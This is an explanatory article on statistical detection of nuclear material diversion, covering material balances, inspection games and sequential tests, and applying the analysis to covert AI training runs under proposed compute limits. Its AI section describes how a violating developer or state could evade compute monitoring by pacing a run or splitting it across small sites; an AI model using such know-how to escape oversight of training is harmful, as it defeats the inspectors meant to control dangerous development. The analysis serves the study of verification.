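# Abrupt and Protracted Diversion: How a Violator's Choice of Pace Tests Sequential Detection, from Nuclear Safeguards to Covert AI Training

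## What inspectors measure, and what abrupt and protracted diversion mean

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections, to check that states do not turn material from civilian nuclear plants into weapons. Diversion is the secret removal of such material for a forbidden purpose. Inspectors can count fuel rods, but in plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder, they have to measure the stock at intervals and judge from imperfect measurements whether any is missing. Their chance of detecting diversion depends heavily on how fast the violator takes the material. Some recent proposals to limit AI training would put inspectors in much the same position, with computing time in place of plutonium.

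Suppose the operator of a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium, wants 50 kg for a weapons programme. He could take all of it in one week, or 1.25 kg a week over a working year of 40 weeks. A weekly stocktaking would almost certainly reveal the single large removal, though only after the plutonium had left the building. With the slower removal, each weekly loss would be too small to distinguish from ordinary measurement error.

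### The material balance

The figures for that plant come from *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, a study by Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985) for the Nuclear Research Center in Karlsruhe, West Germany. Their model plant takes in spent fuel containing 10 tonnes of plutonium a year, operates 200 days a year, and takes inventory every five working days. The interval between two successive inventories is called a balance period.

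At the start of a period the staff measure all the plutonium in the plant, which gives the physical inventory. They add what comes in and subtract what goes out, and the result is the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there at the end. Then they measure the stock again. Book inventory minus the new physical inventory is the material unaccounted for, or MUF. One week in the model plant might look like this:

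| Item | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening physical inventory | 450.60 |
| Plus inputs (15 batches of 16.73 kg) | 250.95 |
| Minus product (10 batches of 25 kg) | 250.00 |
| Minus waste (5 batches of 0.2 kg) | 1.00 |
| Book inventory | 450.55 |
| Closing physical inventory | 447.55 |
| MUF | 3.00 |

All the entries except the closing inventory, an invented figure, follow from the plant's design data.

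Three kilograms of missing plutonium would be a cause for alarm in a store of sealed, countable items, but not necessarily in bulk material. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) treats any non-zero material unaccounted for (MUF) in an item store as a sign of trouble. For bulk material it expects a non-zero MUF, sometimes a negative one (an apparent gain), because every quantity used to calculate it carries measurement error.

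The errors are either random or systematic. Random error varies independently from one measurement to the next, so it tends to average out. Systematic error, such as a scale that reads slightly high, persists until someone recalibrates the instrument, and repeating the measurement does not reduce it. Each 16.73 kg input batch at the plant has a random error and a systematic error, each with a standard deviation of 1%, or about 0.17 kg. Over 15 batches, the random errors partly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of 0.65 kg. The systematic errors all have the same sign, so they add up to a standard deviation of 2.5 kg.

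Avenhaus and colleagues calculate the standard deviation of MUF by adding the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) and taking the square root. The two inventories contribute 8.95, the inputs 6.72, and product and waste together about 0.35, for a total of 16.02 and a standard deviation of 4.0 kg. More than half of the variance comes from the inventories, and most of that comes from the head-end, an area at the front of the plant. It holds 196.5 kg of plutonium, which the staff can measure only to within 1%. The three kilograms in the table are less than one standard deviation, so they are not unusual.

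Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, part of the documentation for a US software package for material accounting, explains that this spread eventually limits every statistical method of analysing a series of MUF values, so regulators often cap the standard deviation of a plant's MUF. The caps cannot be very tight. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA's reference value for the uncertainty of a closed balance is 1%, and 1% of the model plant's yearly throughput is 100 kg, twice what the operator in the example wants.

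Adding up many weeks does not automatically help either, because systematic errors accumulate. Avenhaus and colleagues calculate that over 60 balance periods without recalibration, the standard deviation of the total MUF grows to 154 kg, nearly all of it from these errors. It would be 20.8 kg with recalibration after every period and no systematic error in the inventories.

### False alarms and missed diversions

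Since MUF is never exactly zero in such a plant, the inspector needs a threshold, and raises an alarm when MUF exceeds it. Two probabilities describe how good the rule is. The false-alarm probability is the chance of an alarm when nobody has taken anything. The detection probability is the chance of an alarm when a stated amount has gone. For one balance period with normally distributed errors, Avenhaus and colleagues give the relation

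detection probability = Φ(M/σ − u),

where M is the missing amount, σ is the standard deviation of MUF, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and u is the number of standard deviations at which the inspector sets the threshold. A false-alarm probability of 5% corresponds to u = 1.645. With σ = 4 kg the threshold then lies at about 6.6 kg.

Lowering the threshold catches smaller losses and accuses more innocent operators. Working the formula through for several settings gives an idea of the exchange rate (8 kg is the amount of plutonium that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb):

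| False-alarm probability | Threshold (kg) | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss | Loss detectable with 95% probability (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 | 76% | 11.7 |
| 5% | 6.6 | 64% | 13.2 |
| 1% | 9.3 | 37% | 15.9 |
| 0.1% | 12.4 | 14% | 18.9 |

Avenhaus and colleagues also give the 13.2 kg in the second row. They then state that 1.8 kg would be enough for a 50% chance of detection, which must be a slip. By their own formula, the chance reaches 50% when the loss equals the threshold, about 6.6 kg. A loss of 1.8 kg would set off the alarm only about 12% of the time.

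If the operator takes 50 kg in one week, the loss is more than twelve standard deviations, and any sensible threshold would detect it. At 1.25 kg a week, the chance of an alarm in any given week is about 9%, compared with 5% if he takes nothing. An inspector who tested every week at the 5% level would average two false alarms in a working year of 40 periods, so a single alarm would be weak evidence of diversion.

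Avenhaus and colleagues expect an alarm to be followed by further work, such as a search for mistakes in the data, before an inspector makes any final statement, but they note that no generally accepted procedure for this existed in 1985. They also assume that the operator reports his measurements truthfully. This assumption covers what the IAEA calls diversion into MUF, in which the violator adjusts the books to reflect the removal and hopes that the loss will pass for measurement error. If the violator instead leaves the missing material on the books, the assumption no longer holds, and the inspector has to take independent measurements and compare them with the operator's figures.

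### Abrupt and protracted diversion

The IAEA's definitions use a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The unit allows for processing losses, so it is larger than the amount that ends up in a device and should not be confused with a critical mass. Fifty kilograms of plutonium is a little over six significant quantities.

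The IAEA defines abrupt diversion as the removal of a significant quantity from the declared inventory in a single action. A smaller amount can also count if it makes up a large fraction of the inventory. Protracted diversion is a series of small removals that add up to a significant quantity over a material balance period. The quantity component of the IAEA's inspection goal for a plant covers what inspectors must do to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over the balance period, however it was removed. The timeliness component covers the periodic checks they need to rule out an abrupt diversion during the calendar year.

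How often is often enough? The IAEA works from the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon:

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds such as oxide or nitrate | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

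These estimates are deliberately pessimistic, since they assume that the state has already built the conversion plant, tested the process on substitute materials and finished the non-nuclear parts. Reprocessing plants normally deliver plutonium as nitrate or oxide, so an operator who takes 50 kg in one week might have weapon components within three weeks. An annual balance would almost certainly detect the loss, but too late to be useful, whereas a weekly balance might detect it in time.

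The IAEA and Sandia National Laboratories define protracted diversion differently because they assume balance periods of different lengths. The IAEA places the whole series of small removals inside one material balance period, the time between full stocktakings, which is typically about a year. Sandia describes a protracted loss as one spread over several balance periods or areas. A slow diversion that fits within one annual balance can stretch across 40 weekly ones. Weekly balancing is called near-real-time accountancy, and most of the statistical work on the violator's choice of pace assumes something like it.

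An older definition distinguishes the two by time alone. In *Loss-Pattern Identification in Near-Real-Time Accounting Systems*, a paper for an IAEA symposium, Argentesi, Hafer and colleagues (1982) described abrupt diversion as the removal of a relatively large amount over a short time "such as one week", and protracted diversion as an accumulation of small removals over a long time such as one year. They treated these as the two ends of a range and insisted that a safeguards system has to deal with everything in between, including a violator who takes material in bursts or stops and starts again. The amounts taken in each period make up the diversion pattern, which the inspector does not know in advance. Waiting for more data tends to help the inspector against a slow diversion but wastes time against a fast one.

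### Covert training runs

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, through repeated calculation on specialised chips. A covert training run is one that a developer or state hides from an inspectorate with the power to forbid or supervise it. Here the controlled stock is computing time, and diversion means secretly using it for a forbidden run.

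The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses the standard estimate of 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. He lists Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's openly published model with 405 billion parameters, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which by this formula implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For OpenAI's GPT-5, he cites an outside estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

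FLOP, like kilograms, measure an amount. Computing power is a rate, commonly measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The number of H100-equivalents multiplied by that speed and by the running time gives the maximum FLOP the chips could have delivered, though real runs achieve less, perhaps half.

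Scher and colleagues, who like Rahman work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, drafted the most restrictive training rules Rahman found in the literature. Their agreement, which the United States and China would lead, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit would be 10²³ FLOP for further training of finished models, chiefly those that already exist. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need an advance report and written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would have no oversight.

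A second set of rules would require any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, in computing power or in memory, to be housed in a declared facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few private individuals own that many. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, if fast links join them, or if their owner has networked them "to perform workloads together". So a developer who splits a forbidden run among many small sites breaks the hardware rule as well as the training limit. The violation might still go unnoticed, particularly with low-communication training, which lets scattered groups of chips work on one model over ordinary internet connections.

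A violator training an AI model covertly faces much the same choice of pace. At half their peak speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that could legally stay outside a declared facility, would need about four years. Scher and colleagues chose this hardware limit so that an illegal run on unmonitored chips would take impractically long.

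The comparison with plutonium is weaker for the threshold itself. A significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, reflects what a weapon needs, which changes little. Nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues call their thresholds best guesses, deliberately set low. They also cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 4 × 10²² three years later, and a violator would need to divert far less computing. This is one reason they also want to restrict research on training methods.

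None of this is law. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such an agreement is missing, and Rahman, writing in May 2026, still treated it as a proposal. The enacted rules he lists attach duties to large training runs but don't forbid them. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident reporting on developers who train models above 10²⁶ FLOP. A US executive order that required reports on runs above 10²⁶ FLOP lapsed in January 2025.

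## Finding the diversion pattern that is hardest to detect

An inspector must choose a test before knowing whether the violator will take everything at once, a little every week or something in between. Safeguards researchers treat this as a game. The inspector may choose any test whose false-alarm probability stays at an agreed level, such as 5%. The violator chooses the diversion pattern, splitting a total M into amounts m₁, m₂, …, mₙ for the n balance periods. The inspector tries to maximize the detection probability and the violator tries to minimize it, and neither sees the other's choice in advance.

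In the 1970s Avenhaus and Frick solved the game for a limited set of strategies that they considered reasonable, in *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems*. In 1981 Avenhaus and Jaech gave a solution that covers every possible test, and Avenhaus and colleagues set it out in their study of the model reprocessing plant. The solution builds on a simpler case in which the inspector knows the diversion pattern.

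### A test for a known pattern

Suppose the inspector knows that the operator, if he diverts material, will take an amount mᵢ in week i. The MUF of week i then averages mᵢ if he diverts material and zero if he doesn't. The inspector divides the likelihood of the observed MUFs under diversion by their likelihood under no diversion, and raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds a threshold. This is the Neyman-Pearson test, which has the highest detection probability of any test with the same false-alarm probability.

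With normally distributed errors, the ratio reduces to a weighted sum of the MUF values:

m′ Σ⁻¹ MUF,

where m is the list of amounts taken, MUF is the list of observed values and Σ is their covariance matrix. This matrix is a square table with the variance of each week's MUF on the diagonal. The other entries are covariances, which measure how far the errors of two different weeks move together. The detection probability is Φ(√(m′Σ⁻¹m) − u), with Φ and u as in the formula for a single period.

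At the model plant, two effects with opposite signs correlate the errors of successive weeks. The stocktaking between the two weeks closes the first and opens the second, so if it reads 2 kg low, the first MUF is 2 kg too high and the second is 2 kg too low. This contributes −4.48 to the covariance. A scale that reads high in both weeks raises both MUF values, which contributes +6.61. The total covariance is about 2.14, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.13.

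If the inspector knows that any diversion would happen in the second week, his best test uses the second MUF minus 0.13 times the first. The first week's figure contains no diversion, so it gives him a little information about the measurement errors. Against a loss of 19.89 kg the test is almost infallible, provided the informant was right. The table compares it with a test that simply adds the two MUF values, both at a 5% false-alarm probability:

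| When the 19.89 kg goes | Test designed for a loss in week 2 | Test of the two-week total |
|---|---|---|
| All in week 2 | over 99.9% | 95% |
| Half in each week | 70% | 95% |
| All in week 1 | 1% | 95% |

Most of these figures are calculated here from the plant's variances. The 1% chance of an alarm is lower than the false-alarm probability, so an operator who knew which test was in use would be less likely to set off an alarm by taking the material in week 1 than by taking nothing.

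### The best guarantee

The lowest detection probability that a test gives over all patterns with the same total is its guaranteed detection probability. The inspector who has no informant can look for the test with the highest guarantee. Avenhaus and Jaech found that it is the plainest one available: add up all the MUF values and compare the total with a threshold. Its guaranteed detection probability is

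Φ(M/σ_total − u),

where σ_total is the standard deviation of the summed MUF. The formula has the same form as for a single period, as if the inspector had taken stock only at the beginning and the end.

The violator's best reply is to take, in period i,

mᵢ = M × rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ),

where rᵢ is the sum of row i of the covariance matrix. A row sum is the covariance between one period's MUF and the total, so the violator takes most in the periods whose errors contribute most to the error of the total.

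If the operator takes a total of M, the summed MUF averages M however he divides it up. The test of the total therefore has the same detection probability against every pattern, and the operator cannot lower it by choosing a different one. If the inspector knew that the operator was using the row-sum pattern, the inspector would apply the Neyman-Pearson test for that pattern. The weights of that test, Σ⁻¹m, are all equal, because multiplying by Σ⁻¹ cancels the multiplication by Σ that produced the row sums. The best test against this pattern is therefore also the plain total. Neither side can do better by changing its choice, so the two choices form what game theorists call a saddle point.

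For two weeks at the model plant, the row sums are equal, so the pattern hardest to detect is diverting half the total each week. The variance of the total is 16.02 + 16.02 + 2 × 2.14, or about 36.3, and the standard deviation is 6.03 kg. A 95% detection probability requires a loss of about 3.3 standard deviations, which gives the 19.89 kg in the table. The detectable loss per week is therefore just under 10 kg, down from 13.2 kg for a single week.

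Over 60 weeks, the hardest pattern to detect is almost perfectly even. For a total of 50 kg, the row sums give 0.84 kg in the first and last weeks and 0.83 kg in each of the others. The first and last weeks get slightly more because the errors of the first and last stocktakings remain in the total, while those of the 59 in between cancel out.

The row-sum formula can fail by assigning a negative amount to some period, since the operator cannot put back material he never took. In *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, Avenhaus and Zamir (1994) show that with two periods, this requires a strongly negative correlation and one period measured much more precisely than the other. The operator would then take everything in the less precisely measured period. They also show that the formula cannot give a negative amount if the inventory and flow measurements have independent errors.

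Intermediate inventories do not raise the guaranteed detection probability, although one motive for frequent stocktaking was the hope of detecting smaller losses. They help when the operator uses a pattern other than the hardest one to detect and the inspector has a test suited to it. For a loss of 50 kg over the 60 weeks, the guaranteed detection probability is only 9.3%. If the operator takes the same 50 kg in the first 40 weeks and then stops, and the inspector knows this, the matching Neyman-Pearson test has a detection probability above 99.9%.

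### Why spreading the loss helps the violator

The guarantee depends on M divided by σ_total. A violator who needs a fixed amount cannot change M, but he can take longer, which forces the inspector to add up more weeks of data and increases the error in the total. How fast that error grows depends on the kind of error.

Random errors partly cancel, so their contribution grows with the square root of the number of periods. At the model plant, the random errors in one week's inputs, product and waste have a combined standard deviation of 0.68 kg. Over 60 weeks that grows by a factor of √60, or about 7.7, to 5.2 kg. Systematic errors grow in proportion to the number of periods, from 2.57 kg to 154.3 kg. The first and last inventories add another 3.0 kg, however many weeks lie between them. The square root of the sum of the squares of these three figures is 154.4 kg, which is the value Avenhaus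 and colleagues report for the plant without recalibration.

With weekly recalibration a new systematic error replaces the old one each time, and these errors partly cancel too, which is why the 60-week figure is then only 20.8 kg. The same variances give figures for shorter periods, and with them the chance of detecting a 50 kg loss by testing the total at the end:

| Weeks over which the loss is spread | σ_total without recalibration (kg) | Chance of detecting 50 kg | σ_total with weekly recalibration (kg) | Chance of detecting 50 kg |
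|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | over 99.9% | 4.0 | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26.0 | 61% | 8.9 | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 51.6 | 25% | 12.3 | 99% |
| 40 | 103.0 | 12% | 17.1 | 90% |
| 60 | 154.4 | 9% | 20.8 | 78% |

Taking longer helps the violator in both cases, but far more if the systematic errors persist. For the inspector to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss spread over 60 weeks, the loss must be about 68 kg with weekly recalibration and about 508 kg without it.

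With weekly recalibration, the probability of detecting an operator who takes a steady 1.25 kg a week rises from 9% after one week to 40% after ten and 90% after forty. Without weekly recalibration, it reaches 12% after ten weeks and stays there. The 1.25 kg is half a percent of the 251 kg of plutonium entering the plant each week, so an input measurement that read half a percent too high would, on average, produce the same series of MUF values. An error of that size is plausible because the plant's systematic error for inputs has a standard deviation of one percent. More weeks of data from the same instruments cannot distinguish diversion from measurement error, so the inspector needs other evidence, such as a recalibration or an independent measurement.

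### A verdict that comes too late

The test of the total produces a result only at the end of the last period. At the model plant, sixty balance periods are 300 working days, or a year and a half of operation. If the operator takes 50 kg in the first week, the inspector waits another 59 weeks before testing. The state could have made its weapon parts long before then.

By then he will probably miss it as well, because the test has the same detection probability against every pattern. A single removal of 50 kg, which a weekly test would almost certainly catch, also has only a 9.3% chance of causing an alarm. To get the best guarantee, the inspector has to discard the information in the individual weeks, so he can no longer reliably catch an abrupt diversion. Avenhaus and colleagues describe a general conflict between a high detection probability, for which the inspector should test as late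 as possible, and a short detection time, for which he should take intermediate inventories and test each one.

The inspector could instead look for the test with the shortest expected time to detection. But no single period makes detection certain, so the calculation has to cover an endless series of periods, over which most tests will eventually raise a false alarm. The overall false-alarm probability is then useless as a limit, and the inspector has to specify an average time between false alarms instead. For independent weekly tests at the 5% level, that average is 20 weeks. Avenhaus and colleagues knew of no solution to this problem comparable to the Neyman-Pearson test. An endless test is also a poor fit for a safeguards authority, which has to declare at regular intervals that no material is missing.

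A compromise is to check the running total after every period, as the CUMUF test does. In the two-week example, this lowers the guarantee from 95% to 92.6%, and the hardest pattern to detect becomes a single removal in the last week.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The game assumes a fixed total M, but the inspector can choose the best test without knowing it. The threshold for the summed MUF depends only on the measurement errors and the false-alarm probability, so the same test is best for 8 kg and for 50 kg. The inspector needs M only to calculate the test's probability of detecting the diversion.

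The dates matter more, because the proof assumes that the whole diversion falls within the n periods that the inspector adds up. For example, at a plant with weekly recalibration and a 40-week accounting year, the inspector has a 90% chance of detecting 50 kg taken within one year. If the operator instead takes 25 kg late in one year and 25 kg early in the next, the chance of detection is about 43% in each year, or roughly two in three overall.

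The assumption of honest data is more serious, because the row-sum pattern solves only the game in which that assumption holds. Avenhaus (1981), in *Nuclear Material Accountancy and Data verification (The MUF-D-Problem)*, points out that an inspector who has to check the operator's figures needs one test of the differences between those figures and his own, and another of the balance itself. Besides choosing the timing, the operator can then let part of the loss show up as MUF and hide the rest by falsifying data. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat data verification as a game of its own, alongside material accountancy.

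About 95% of the variance of the 60-week total comes from one source, the systematic error in the input measurements. Many small independent errors usually add up to something close to a normal distribution, but that doesn't justify assuming normality when one error dominates the sum. The formula is therefore accurate only to the extent that this error is itself normally distributed, and the inspector also has to know its size. If its standard deviation were 1.5% instead of the assumed 1%, the real false-alarm probability would be 13%, not 5%.

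### When timing has a payoff

So far we have assumed that the violator has decided to divert and cares only about escaping detection. Avenhaus and Zamir also model the decision whether to divert. In their model, the operator gains 1 from undetected diversion, loses b if the diversion is detected, and loses less than b from a false alarm. As long as timing does not matter, the pattern that is hardest to detect and the best test stay the same. The inspector uses the payoffs to set the false-alarm probability at the point where the operator is indifferent between diverting and behaving legally, so a slightly stricter test would deter him.

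If false alarms do not harm the operator, he is indifferent between diverting and not diverting when the detection probability is 1/(1 + b). If detection is as bad for him as success is good, the inspector needs a detection probability of just over 50% to deter him. The 9.3% guaranteed for a 50 kg loss would deter him only if detection were nearly ten times as bad as success is good.

Avenhaus and Zamir then give timing a value, in a game with two balance periods. The inspector suffers an additional loss d for each unit of material that goes in the first period, where one unit is the whole amount the operator needs. The operator may also break off after seeing the first MUF. The equations were too complicated to solve exactly, so they calculated numerical examples. With b = 2, and an alarm costing the inspector 0.8 times as much as an undetected diversion, they obtained:

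| Inspector's loss from early diversion (d) | First-period alarm threshold (units) | Share taken in first period | False-alarm probability | Chance of missing the diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.28 | 50% | 8.0% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 2.27 | 44% | 8.5% | 61% |
| 0.6 | 1.72 | 32% | 10.6% | 60% |

The more an early loss hurts the inspector, the lower he sets the first threshold, and the operator responds by shifting his diversion to the second period. The error probabilities change much less than the strategies. The chance of a miss is high in every example because the assumed measurement error is as large as the whole amount the operator needs.

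These examples assume that the operator follows a single diversion plan if he diverts at all. Avenhaus and Zamir expected the equilibrium to have this form but did not prove it, and for more than two periods they offered only conjectures. The operator in their model also gains nothing from having the material sooner, but a state in a hurry to build a weapon would presumably accept a higher risk of detection to get it faster.

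Later work makes time to detection the main payoff. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, collect and extend a large family of models, many of which measure success by the time between the start of a violation and its detection, which the inspector tries to shorten and the operator tries to lengthen. These models reflect the IAEA's stated aim of deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection". In one of them, due to Avenhaus and Canty, both sides can adjust their plans after each inspection, and inspections can raise false alarms or miss violations. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games over Time*, study a single inspection with both kinds of error, where the inspector's loss grows in proportion to the delay in detection.

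Other models replace the gradual loss with a deadline. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines a critical time within which the inspector must detect a violation for the agreement to serve its purpose. The IAEA uses conversion times in a similar way, since detecting the loss of plutonium oxide after two months is little better than never detecting it.

Most of these timing models concern when an inspector should carry out a small number of inspections, which is a different problem from the one Avenhaus and Jaech solved. The models treat the violation as one activity with a starting date, so the operator chooses only when to begin. They do not show how he should divide 50 kg over 60 weeks if the inspector values both a high detection probability and an early alarm.

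## Choosing a sequential test: what each one catches and misses

Testing the 60-week total gives the best guarantee, but the inspector learns nothing until the 60 weeks are over. If he wants an alarm sooner, he needs a sequential test, which he applies after every balance period to decide whether to raise an alarm or continue. The tests that Avenhaus and colleagues examined differ mainly in how much past data they use. A test of single periods ignores all earlier periods, the CUMUF test adds up everything since the beginning, and the CUSUM test drops the past whenever the running sum shows no sign of a loss. A violator who knows which test the inspector uses can choose his diversion pattern accordingly.

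### A separate test of each period

The simplest procedure is to compare each week's MUF with a threshold and ignore the other weeks. Sixty tests give sixty chances of a false alarm, so the inspector has to set the threshold higher than he would for a single balance. If the weekly results are independent and he wants an overall false-alarm probability α over n periods, each test may have a false-alarm probability of

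1 − (1 − α)^(1/n).

A 5% false-alarm probability over 60 weeks corresponds to 0.085% a week. Meeting that weekly limit raises the alarm threshold from 1.645 to 3.14 standard deviations, or from about 6.6 kg to 12.6 kg at the model plant.

The single-week test suits abrupt diversion, with a 95% chance of detecting about 19 kg taken in one week. It is nearly useless against protracted diversion. An operator who takes 1.25 kg a week raises the chance of an alarm in any given week only from 0.085% to 0.24%. The evidence against him is the small excess that recurs week after week, but the test considers each week separately.

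### Average run length

The calculation above assumes that testing ends after 60 weeks. Without an end date, the overall false-alarm probability approaches 100%, so it is no use as a limit. At 5% per test, it reaches 87% after 40 weeks.

Statisticians use the average run length instead, which is the expected number of periods until the test raises an alarm. Without diversion it should be long, and with diversion it should be short. For independent tests of single periods,

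average run length without diversion = 1/α,

average run length with a constant loss = 1/(1 − β),

where α is now the false-alarm probability of one test and 1 − β is its detection probability. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes the classical aim of change detection in similar terms: to keep the expected delay as short as possible after a change whose date nobody knows.

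The time to the first false alarm varies widely. With α = 5%, the average run length without diversion is 20 periods, but half of all first false alarms come within 14 periods, and one in twenty comes in the first period. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Exercise 4*, a tutorial for its accounting software, inspectors commonly tune safeguards tests to a false-alarm probability of 5% per year. With 40 weekly balances a year, this allows about 0.13% per test, or one false alarm in roughly 780 weeks.

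### Removing the correlation between periods

Successive MUF values are correlated, as in the two-week example, because neighbouring periods share an inventory and all periods share the systematic errors. At the model plant without recalibration, the correlation is 0.13 between neighbouring weeks and 0.41 between weeks further apart, which share the systematic errors but no inventory. With weekly recalibration, only the effect of the shared inventory remains, so the correlation is −0.28 between neighbouring weeks and zero between all others.

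The remedy is to subtract from each MUF the part that earlier values predict. For two periods the formula is

transformed MUF₁ = MUF₁

transformed MUF₂ = MUF₂ − [cov(MUF₁, MUF₂) / var(MUF₁)] × MUF₁.

The fraction in brackets is the slope of the line that best predicts the second value from the first. If both have the same variance σ², the slope equals their correlation ρ, and subtracting the prediction reduces the variance of the second value to σ²(1 − ρ²). For later periods, the inspector subtracts a weighted sum of all earlier MUF values, choosing weights that make the result uncorrelated with each of them. Since the errors are normally distributed, uncorrelated values are also independent, so the inspector can calculate thresholds with the simple formula for separate tests.

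With weekly recalibration the slope is −0.28, so the inspector adds 28% of the first MUF to the second. K. B. Stewart devised the method in 1958 to get a better opening inventory. At the end of a week the inspector has a measured inventory and a book inventory. He can average the two, giving more weight to the more precise one, instead of discarding the book figure. In the earlier sample week, the measured inventory was 447.55 kg and the book inventory was 450.55 kg. Weights of 72% and 28% give an opening inventory of 448.39 kg for the next week. If the missing 3 kg were a real loss, part of it would carry over into the next balance, giving the inspector another chance to notice it. With the plant's variances, a steady loss of 1.25 kg a week is 0.31 standard deviations of an ordinary MUF but settles at about 0.47 standard deviations of a transformed one.

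Without recalibration, the transformation can hide a steady loss. If the operator has been taking 1.25 kg a week since the first week, the earlier MUF values predict the later ones well, and the inspector subtracts the loss together with the systematic error. By the tenth week, the expected transformed value is only a few hundredths of a standard deviation. A diversion that starts after many clean weeks is much easier to detect, because the inspector has by then used those weeks to estimate the systematic error, and the standard deviation of the transformed MUF has dropped from 4.0 kg to about 2.5 kg.

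Transformed values can also have a negative average even though the operator never puts any material back. If he takes 20 kg in the first of two weeks and nothing in the second, the slope of 0.13 gives the second transformed value an average of −2.7 kg. For long series, Avenhaus and colleagues therefore use two-sided tests, which raise an alarm for unusually low or high values.

Current software also divides each transformed value by its standard deviation. Sandia National Laboratories calls the result SITMUF, for standardized independent MUF. Its values have a mean of about zero and a standard deviation of about one, so the alarm thresholds depend only on the length of the series, not on the plant. The calculation has also become easier, because the software factors the covariance matrix Σ into a triangular matrix C and its transpose, Σ = CC′, and multiplies the list of MUF values by the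 inverse of C. The inspector still has to know Σ, however, and Avenhaus and colleagues left open how well the transformed tests work if Σ is wrong.

### The truncated CUMUF test

The CUMUF test works with the running total

CUMUFᵢ = MUF₁ + MUF₂ + … + MUFᵢ.

After each period i before the last, the inspector compares the running total with a threshold sᵢ. If the total is higher, he raises an alarm; otherwise he waits for the next balance. "Truncated" means the test stops after an agreed number of periods, n. The inspector can report a loss at any time but can confirm that nothing is missing only at the end. Avenhaus and colleagues use simulation to find thresholds that give every check the same false-alarm probability and keep the probability for the whole series at 5%. After an alarm, the running total is also an unbiased estimate of the amount missing.

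As in the two-week example, the hardest pattern for this test to detect is removing the whole amount in the last period. Anything taken earlier counts the same in the final check, but it also raises the intermediate totals and gives the inspector more chances of an alarm. An operator who waits until the last period faces only the final check. That check has a higher alarm threshold than a single test of the total would, because the earlier checks have used up part of the permitted 5%.

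To improve the guarantee, the inspector could give the earlier checks less of the 5% and the last one more. Avenhaus and colleagues show that, for losses large enough to matter, the best division gives everything to the last check. That is the plain test of the total again, with no early alarm at all. Equal shares are therefore a compromise, and in the two-week example the price is modest. The table compares the CUMUF test with separate one-sided tests of the two transformed MUF values, for a loss of 19.89 kg and an overall false-alarm probability of 5%:

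| When the 19.89 kg goes | Plain total | Truncated CUMUF test | Separate tests of transformed MUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half in each week | 95% | 93.6% | 88% |
| All in week 2 | 95% | 92.6% | 99.9% |
| All in week 1 | 95% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The first two rows come from Avenhaus and colleagues, and the third follows from their formulas. The separate tests do well against a single removal in either week, since 19.89 kg is about five standard deviations. They do worst when the removal is split almost exactly evenly between the weeks, because each half is about 2.5 standard deviations, not far above the threshold of 1.95. The CUMUF test has a higher worst-case detection probability, 92.6% against 88%, but it is weaker against a late removal.

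Over many periods the weakness against late losses becomes severe. At the model plant without recalibration, the first week's CUMUF threshold is at most 12.6 kg, so the test would almost certainly detect a 50 kg loss that week. By week 60 the running total has a standard deviation of 154 kg, and if the operator takes the same 50 kg then, the chance of an alarm is below 9.3%. *CuMUF*, a page of Sandia National Laboratories' software documentation, also describes the running total as strong against protracted losses early in a series and weaker against later ones.

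### Page's CUSUM test

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy for this problem in industrial quality control, where a machine may run well for months before it goes out of adjustment. His test keeps a running sum Sᵢ, which starts at zero. After each new value xᵢ the inspector calculates

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − k)

and raises an alarm if Sᵢ exceeds a threshold h. He subtracts the reference value k every time, so the sum tends to fall when nothing is missing, and whenever it would turn negative he sets it back to zero. As Baron and Malov (2025), in *Practical Properties of the CUSUM Process*, point out, Sᵢ is also the largest sum of xⱼ − k over any unbroken run of periods up to the present, or zero if all these sums are negative. The inspector is in effect testing every possible starting date at once.

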